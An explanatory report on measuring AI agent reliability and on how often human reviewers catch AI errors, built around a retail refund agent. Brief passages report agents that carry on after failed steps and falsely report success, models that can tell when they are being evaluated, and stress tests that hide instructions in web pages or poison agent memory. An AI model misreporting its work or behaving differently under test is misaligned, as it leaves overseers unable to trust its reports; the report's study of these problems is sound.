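Discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. The tester pairs every right decision with every wrong one and calculates how often the right one had the higher confidence, usually counting ties as half. In the same example, discrimination is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The agent's stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right, but more than half of its errors (800 of 1,400) are among the decisions it was most confident about. That is a serious weakness if the retailer wants to use confidence to choose which cases people review.

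Rabanser and colleagues base their overall predictability score on the Brier score, which penalises both faults. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

The safety score, already worked out for the refund agent, is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

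The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1 of 100 tasks has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its reliability score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

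### Two agents that both score 90%

Accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same requests every time or fails at random. An agent that always solves the same 90% of requests and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy as one with a 90% chance of solving each request.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right on all five runs | 0.90 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
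| Right at least once in five runs | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 |

Each agent would get 1,000 of a month's 10,000 requests wrong. Rabanser and colleagues consider the steady agent far more manageable, because its failures form a fixed set that engineers can find and fix. If the failures are gift-card orders, for example, the retailer can send those orders to staff. The erratic agent has no fixed set of failures to exclude. It also treats identical customers differently, which exposes the retailer to complaints and perhaps to legal claims.

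If the erratic agent's errors are independent, the retailer can raise its accuracy to 97.2% by having it decide each request three times and taking the majority. In practice, one model's errors on the same request are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Voting does not help the steady agent. Voting also works only if the agent proposes decisions and separate software pays afterwards, since three runs with access to the payment system could issue three refunds.

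Running each request only five times also inflates the consistency score on average, because chance moves the observed p away from its true value. The erratic agent would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent that tossed a coin would average 0.2 instead of 0. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

### Two years of models compared

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the 26 airline tasks they used include refunds, cancellations and changed bookings.

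Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could. They also had another model write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

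Over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low because models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

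In the robustness tests, most models coped well with timeouts and error messages, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. This suggests testing the refund agent on many phrasings of the same complaint. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation on τ-bench for every model.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. A plausible explanation is that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs, but the study didn't test this. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for each model. An early preprint of the study contained a mistake in how outcome consistency was calculated, so figures quoted from it may be wrong.

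The study's main weakness is its narrow coverage. It has only 26 airline tasks, so each one changes the score by almost 4 percentage points, and each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Running the models at zero temperature probably made them look more reliable than they would be in use, where agents often run with more randomness.

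The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues claim. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence gets a predictability score of 0.91, while one that is right half the time and always states 50% gets 0.75. Neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its right decisions from its wrong ones, so the difference in score comes entirely from accuracy.

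### Newer models

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested newer models on work much closer to the refund agent's. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and office support, such as refunding part of an order, and ran each model 20 times on every task. Software then checked the final state of the database, so an agent that refunded the right item but also changed another customer's record failed.

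| Model | Success on one run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 succeeded about equally often on a single run, but Astra solved well over twice as many tasks every time. Astra resembles the steady agent. With a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to the erratic agent, since it solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

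Retail was the easiest field on average, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs there, which is far too low for a system that sends money without supervision. Most failures began with a tool error or failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from, and sometimes it continued as if the step had worked. In about a tenth of failures, averaged across models, the agent changed a record but left it wrong. In some of these cases it also reported success, so a retailer that relied on its report would miss the error. The simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their minds, so results with real customers could be worse.

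A model that is consistent at one kind of work may not be consistent at another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 software engineering tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (47 compared with 36). Astra's advantage in consistency disappeared on financial audits. According to *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Astra's success rate fell from 44% on one run to 13% when it had to succeed on all eight, while Opus 5.5's fell from 69% to 44%. The retailer therefore can't judge how consistent its refund agent is from results on programming tasks.

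Five runs on one afternoon may also miss changes over time. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers tested whether models would reject 30 engineering problems that had no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model behind the service or whether Opus 5 had always varied that much. A customer of the service couldn't tell either, which is a reason to repeat part of any test at intervals.

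### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement, because two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways. They accept that a perfectly capable agent would also be reliable, since an agent that is always right is always consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states 100% confidence. But they call this point practically empty, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tasks as the agents improve.

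High accuracy does force an agent to be fairly consistent, at least on the requests it was tested on. For a given accuracy, the formulas give the lowest outcome consistency when the agent has the same chance of success on every request. An agent with 60% accuracy can score as low as 0.04. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 98%, the refund agent's accuracy in a normal month, it is 0.92.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks in which an agent has to work through a series of connected software services. For the strongest models, the rate of success on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, but for the small GPT-5.4 mini it was 26.3 points below. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents in a game engine, found that the share of tasks solved in all five runs was about 31 points lower than the share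 solved at least once. But the models ranked in nearly the same order whether they were judged by one run or by all five (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

So a buyer who knew only the accuracy scores would usually pick one of the more consistent models, though Astra and Kimi-K3 are exceptions to this pattern. On the financial audits, GLM-5.2 succeeded on 29% of single runs against Astra's 44%, but it succeeded on all eight runs slightly more often, at 16% against 13%. The objection is also weaker for robustness, because the refund agent's drop in January came from a change in the orders, which no number of repeat runs on the normal month's requests would have predicted.

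### How many trials a rare failure needs

None of these scores is a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't provide one, because nobody can yet list the demands that a general-purpose agent will face. The retailer, however, can estimate a failure rate because its agent does one job within a written operating envelope, and the retailer can draw test requests from that envelope.

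Suppose it wants to show that the agent discloses personal data in fewer than 1 in 5,000 requests, and plans a test in which it hopes to see no disclosure at all. If the true rate were p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The test is convincing if an agent exactly at the limit would be unlikely to pass it. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

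(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p = 1/5,000, n is 14,977 trials. Dividing 3 by the rate, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three, gives about the same answer, 15,000. The 95% is the chance that the test catches an agent that fails at exactly this rate, so such an agent would still pass by luck one time in twenty.

If one failure occurs, the retailer can still prove its claim, but it needs about 4.7 / p trials instead of 3 / p.

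| Limit to prove | Trials, no failure | Trials, one failure | Time at 10,000 requests a month (no failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 | 18 days |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 2½ years |

The retailer has to decide in advance how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If a team dismisses each failure as a glitch and restarts the count, almost any agent will eventually complete the required trials without a failure.

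An agent that only just meets the limit will probably fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 50,000, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A company that wants a good agent to pass must run more trials and allow a few failures, or build an agent with a failure rate far below the limit.

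The total is also weak evidence about small groups. If 6% of the retailer's requests are in languages other than English, 15,000 typical trials contain 900 of them. If none of those 900 fails, they support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 300 for that group. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 5,000 for that group alone, the retailer would need 15,000 such requests, which take more than two years to arrive.

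### Repeated runs are worth less than new cases

It is tempting to make up the numbers by repetition. Say the retailer writes 3,000 scenarios and runs each of them five times, which makes 15,000 trials. The runs of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 15,000 different requests. The usual correction divides the number of trials by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 15,000 trials then provide about as much evidence as 5,000 independent ones, so if none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 5,000.

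Repeating each scenario more often barely helps, because at that correlation 3,000 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 6,000 independent trials, however many times each is run. The retailer would do better to run 15,000 different scenarios once each and keep repeated runs for measuring consistency. The correction is an approximation, because statisticians derived it for averages, not for tests without failures. A test with no failures also gives no information about ρ, so the retailer has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value.

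Wan and colleagues' results show how much the assumption of independence matters. On some of their tasks, all 95 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success on such a task would be about 3%. But the attempts came from 19 models with five attempts each, and counting each model as one trial raises the bound to 14.6%. Many of the models have related origins, and counting only the roughly seven separate development lines raises it to 34.8%. In the study's main comparison, treating all runs as independent would have made the margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

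### Failures too rare to test for

Testing becomes impractical as the limit gets stricter, a problem Littlewood and Strigini described for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). At the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, by the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if engineers know only that a system has worked for some period without failing, the odds that it will get through another period of the same length are about even. By the same reasoning, after 15,000 clean refund requests, the retailer would have about an even chance that the next 15,000 will be clean too.

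Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. After any major change to the software, the earlier miles might no longer count.

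These results limit what testing can show. Where the retailer has removed the agent's access, as with bulk exports, it can rely instead on permissions in ordinary software, which engineers can inspect. It can't rule out wrong refusals this way, because an agent that decides refunds must be able to refuse them.

### What driving records add

Failure rates can be calculated for self-driving cars because companies recorded both the failures and the miles driven. Few records of AI agents include a comparable measure of use. Pan and colleagues point out that registries of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how many tasks the systems had performed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

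The California data cover December 2017 to November 2019. The cars have changed a great deal since then, so the figures are useful only as an illustration of the method.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% (could be chance) |

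Waymo had the highest raw count and Pony AI the lowest, but Waymo had the lowest rate per mile and Zoox the highest, at about seven times Waymo's. A retailer that tracked only the number of complaints would similarly misjudge its performance every January, when it handles more returns.

The trends also had to be corrected for extra variation in the monthly counts. The simplest model of random events assumes that they occur independently, which makes the variance of monthly counts predictable. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice the predicted amount, perhaps because disengagements clustered on certain routes or after certain updates. Waymo seemed to be improving slightly under the simple model, but with the extra variation included, the trend was no longer distinguishable from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring instead of reporting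 progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI were still distinguishable from no change after the same correction. Refund errors are likely to cluster as well, for instance after a change to the payment software, so two good months in a row may be very weak evidence of improvement.

Crashes are better evidence of danger than disengagements, and self-driving cars have now travelled far enough to compare their more common kinds of crash with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found significantly fewer crashes with injuries than human benchmarks would predict for the same distance. That distance is about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated is needed for deaths, so the record could support a claim about injuries long before it could support one about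 deaths. Waymo was analysing its own cars, although it published its crash data for others to check.

### Stress testing

Ordinary requests are an inefficient way to find unusual failures. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first, then concentrating on conditions near the limits of what the agent is designed to handle. In accelerated testing, engineers can send the agent many more requests than it would get in normal use, give it difficult or corrupted inputs, or disrupt its environment with timeouts and changed data formats. They can also plant false information in the agent's memory or hide instructions in a web page. The aim is to see how performance declines and whether the safeguards detect the fault, contain it and recover from it.

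Stress testing can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that an agent pays twice only when the payment system times out, and that the system times out in 1 of 1,000 requests. Showing with ordinary requests that the agent pays twice in fewer than 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 trials. If the tester forces a timeout every time, 150 trials without a double payment are enough to show that the agent pays twice after fewer than 1 in 50 timeouts. Multiplying that limit by the timeout rate gives a double payment rate below 1 in 50,000 requests.

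The saving assumes that the retailer knows how often timeouts happen, that timeouts are the only cause of double payments, and that the artificial timeouts resemble real ones. The retailer can check the first in its logs, but the second is much harder to know. Without these assumptions, a failure rate from a stress test is not a forecast, and a retailer that quoted it as one could make its agent look far more dangerous than it is. The failures found this way are still valuable, because each can become a new row in the failure analysis.

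Testers should also stress-test the whole system. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disrupted the web traffic between an agent and its tools. How well the agent handled the disruption depended on the software around the model as well as the model, so testing the model alone would miss an important source of failures.

### When the test is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester can tell a right decision from a wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Some had wrong answers in the key and others had ambiguous instructions. If correct work were marked wrong on every faulty task, a perfect agent would score 52% on the original 50.

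They compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks, and so were predictability and safety for nearly all agents. Calibration improved most, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve. A faulty key can mark the same correct decision wrong every time, so the agent appears consistently bad at something it does well.

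Careful checking doesn't remove all such faults from a benchmark. Wan and colleagues tested each task's grading software before use with a blank answer, a correct one and a sabotaged one. A reviewer then tried to trick the finished graders and still found six ways to do so, all of which the team fixed. No model ever succeeded on 18 of the 226 longer tasks, where the graders checked steps that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Reference solutions passed, so the tasks were solvable, but the researchers left open whether the failures came from the instructions or the models. Excluding the suspect tasks raises the headline result, average success on the longest tasks, from 61% to 74%.

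Errors in the key matter most when the retailer is trying to prove a very low rate. If the key is wrong in 1 of 1,000 cases, it will have about 15 wrong answers in a test of 15,000 requests, while an agent at a limit of 1 in 5,000 would make about three errors. Staff can recheck the few decisions that the test marks as failures. A real failure that the key marks as correct is harder to find, and staff can only look for it by checking a sample of the apparent successes by hand.

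The agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance.

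## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The refund agent will still make some errors however well the retailer tests it, and the retailer may rely on employees to catch them before any refund is paid. That check's value depends on how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct decisions, since rejecting everything would catch every error but be useless. Measuring either rate requires cases with known correct answers, so most researchers write the wrong outputs themselves and tell participants that an AI produced them.

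### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 already on it. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong, and a list beside the work showed which of its five answers were correct, so a teacher could find the fair mark by counting. In the harsh version four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher saw one version with one label and then entered a mark. The outcome was the distance from the fair mark:

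gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3 points. The average gaps were:

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by only 14%, and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 0.10 to 0.50 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The interval there is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although a combined analysis found that the label mattered more in the harsh case. For a retailer, the harsh case is more worrying because it resembles a wrongful refusal.

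The label explains only a small part of the error that teachers left uncorrected. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, they removed little more than half of the 3-point error on average, and they removed less when the mark was lenient. These are average marks, so they don't show how many teachers noticed the error. Errors should be harder to see in real marking, where teachers have no list that gives away the answer. On the other hand, teachers may take more care with real marking than with a seven-minute survey that affected no student's grade.

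Deference to the AI's harsh mark was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The margins of error for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so Goulas and colleagues advise caution. But the results give the retailer no reason to assume that its most tech-savvy employees will be its best reviewers.

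### Checking figures in emissions reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports how often people in an experiment caught particular kinds of error. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the US who do small paid tasks online. Each person checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand. They scored participants on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

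| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The last group of errors was hard to catch even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Participants also rejected correct figures. Only 21% accepted one from BlackBerry's report. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

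Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. Requiring a correction led people to accept more wrong figures but also to reject fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors, which is fair where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

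Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference to later checking.

The experiment has no group that extracted the figures without an AI's suggestion, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people worse at the task. Each catch rate is also based on very few tables. A professional who checks emissions data every day would presumably know the definitions.

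### Doctors given wrong advice

Many professionals follow wrong advice even on subjects they know. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Bond and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 30 physicians and automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs). *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including these two.

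| Readers | Accuracy without wrong advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| ECGs: other physicians | 86.4% | 27.4% |
| ECGs: cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% |

Readers counted as right in the last column only if they rejected the suggestion and found the correct answer, so those figures are effectively the rates at which readers caught errors. The most expert group in each experiment did best but still missed more than half of the errors.

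Doctors may take more care when a patient's treatment depends on the answer. *Black Box Warning* mentions an older study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated ECG readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This implies that they caught about 75% of these errors, a much higher share than in the experiments, but the errors they missed still led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

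Language models also give written reasons for their diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 84.9% and 90.5% for the others.

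These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed advice were right on only about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial was small, and ChatGPT-4o is an old model. A newer model would make fewer errors, but nothing in the trial suggests that doctors would catch a larger share of them.

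*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI explanations on 111 medical students. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 exam-style questions with no AI help, with reliable help, or with help that sounded authoritative but was flawed. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. With so few students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The students' confidence also didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the errors.

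Other studies found experienced doctors much harder to mislead. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which wrong explanations from a language model cut laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that wrong suggestions about ear infections generally lowered accuracy but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. Experience evidently helps, but its effect varies so much between tasks that a retailer couldn't use any of these figures to estimate how often its own reviewers would catch errors.

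### Reviewers who trust the AI too little

Reviewers can also give accurate AI predictions too little weight. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians judged written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing one more piece of evidence. Some learned that the evidence was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

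The physicians gave the AI less weight than an equally accurate dipstick test, which supports the claim of under-reliance if they give dipsticks the right weight. Those who did use the AI treated its positive and negative results as equally informative when they weren't, and they double-counted information when they saw the AI's prediction together with evidence that merely repeated it. In this experiment, the AI led to more antibiotic prescriptions.

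*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

A doctor can both under-rely and over-rely on an AI, giving its advice too little weight on average but still following it in cases where it is wrong, because the advice itself doesn't show that it is wrong. Romeo and Conti's review probably overstates how common over-reliance is, since its search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance" but no equivalent for distrust.

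### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they act on a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an experiment by Matzen and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than to notice a false alarm. Employees who review the refund agent's payments would likewise find it easier to spot a strange payee than a complaint that the agent should have passed to a human but didn't.

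People can show automation bias without thinking highly of the AI. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as poorer when it supposedly came from an AI, yet relied on it anyway. The Greek teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, in both the harsh and the lenient versions. But Goulas and colleagues explain most of the extra deference to harsh AI marks by saying that teachers saw the AI as able and responsible. That explanation is tentative at best, because the teachers gave their ratings after they had entered their marks.

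People who appear to defer to an algorithm sometimes follow it because it confirms what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people an algorithm's scores for teachers and asked them to decide whether to renew the teachers' contracts. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. If employees reviewing an AI's refund decisions were selective in the same way, they would be most likely to let a wrongful refusal through when they already suspected the customer.

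People try to save effort when they check AI output. The participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer errors, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in a fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. People also defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The retailer should expect more unchecked approvals if a reviewer has to open three systems to confirm a payee than if one screen shows the names of payer and payee side by side.

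People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. The experiments on AI errors used frequent errors. The researchers made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions wrong, along with half of the recommendations in Pakistan and four of the seven scored emissions figures. The refund agent gets only 2% of requests wrong in a normal month. At two minutes a case, an employee would review about 240 requests a day and meet fewer than five errors. If refund reviews resemble visual search, the catch rate would be lower than one measured with frequent errors, and it would fall further as the agent improved.

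A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer look well founded. In the Columbia experiment, the language model's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Both effects were the largest of any condition. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. To test this, researchers would have to present the same wrong answer in fluent and in clumsy wording and compare the results.

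Finally, reviewers can't catch an error without the knowledge to recognise it. Missing knowledge explains the drop from 82% to 31% in the emissions experiment better than laziness does, since people spent about as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones. A catch rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. For example, the retailer's employees might catch 80% of the agent's errors on single-card orders but only 31% of its errors on gift-card orders, because few of them know how to split a refund.

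| | Normal month | January |
|---|---|---|
| Single-card errors | 48 | 42 |
| Gift-card errors | 152 | 608 |
| Caught | 86 | 222 |
| Missed | 114 | 428 |
| Catch rate | 43% | 34% |

The employees work exactly as well in January as before, but almost four times as many errors get past them. The check and the agent both become less reliable that month, for the same reason.

### Which remedies have measured effects

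Some of the best evidence supports having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think: showing the AI's answer only on request and making people wait for it. Romeo and Conti report that these measures significantly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with adding an explanation or a statement of uncertainty. Participants liked and trusted them less. Agudo and colleagues also found that people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

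However, Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who saw the AI's advice first diagnosed more accurately overall than those who judged first, although wrong advice misled them more. Those who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and sometimes trusted the AI too much afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who reassessed mammograms with AI help changed their classification in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, mostly upwards. No group reread the images without the AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking twice.

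Having reviewers judge each request before seeing the refund agent's decision also uses up most of the labour that the agent saves. If an independent decision takes ten minutes, 10,000 requests a month take about 1,667 hours, five times as long as two-minute reviews. The retailer could do this for only a small share of cases.

Explanations are popular, but they have often failed to help people catch wrong AI advice. In the experiments that Romeo and Conti review, heatmaps showing where an AI had detected disease helped radiologists when the AI was right, but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Complex explanations overloaded people, very simple ones made them more vulnerable to error, and offering several formats didn't help them detect wrong recommendations. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that every type of explanation tested made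 non-experts more accurate at judging whether a mole was cancerous. Most of the gain came from recognising harmless moles, though, so the result is weak evidence that explanations help people catch an AI's errors. For refunds, a link to the order record is probably more useful than a paragraph of reasons, since the reviewer can check the record.

Warning reviewers about AI errors is relatively inexpensive, and the EU AI Act already expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who received none. This is weaker evidence than a count of errors caught, because it relies on participants' memory. In a study of dashboards for selecting job candidates, Kupfer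 and colleagues found that telling people about possible AI errors led them to check more thoroughly, which was associated with better decisions.

There is less evidence that general training in AI helps. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of it and were still misled, but every participant was trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than people who knew very little or a great deal. Training in the subject being reviewed looks more promising. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians by Kücking and colleagues, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice about wounds. Dikmen and Burns found that giving non-experts relevant subject knowledge made them rely less on wrong predictions. The wound care result is a correlation,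 and people who choose such training may differ in other ways, but the retailer would still do better to teach its reviewers the gift-card rules than how language models work.

Attempts to adjust people's trust have mostly failed. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, asking physicians to judge the AI's reliability did not improve their diagnoses. They overestimated its accuracy by about 30% and got no feedback about the error. Tatasciore and Loft gave people feedback on their trust, but that didn't help either.

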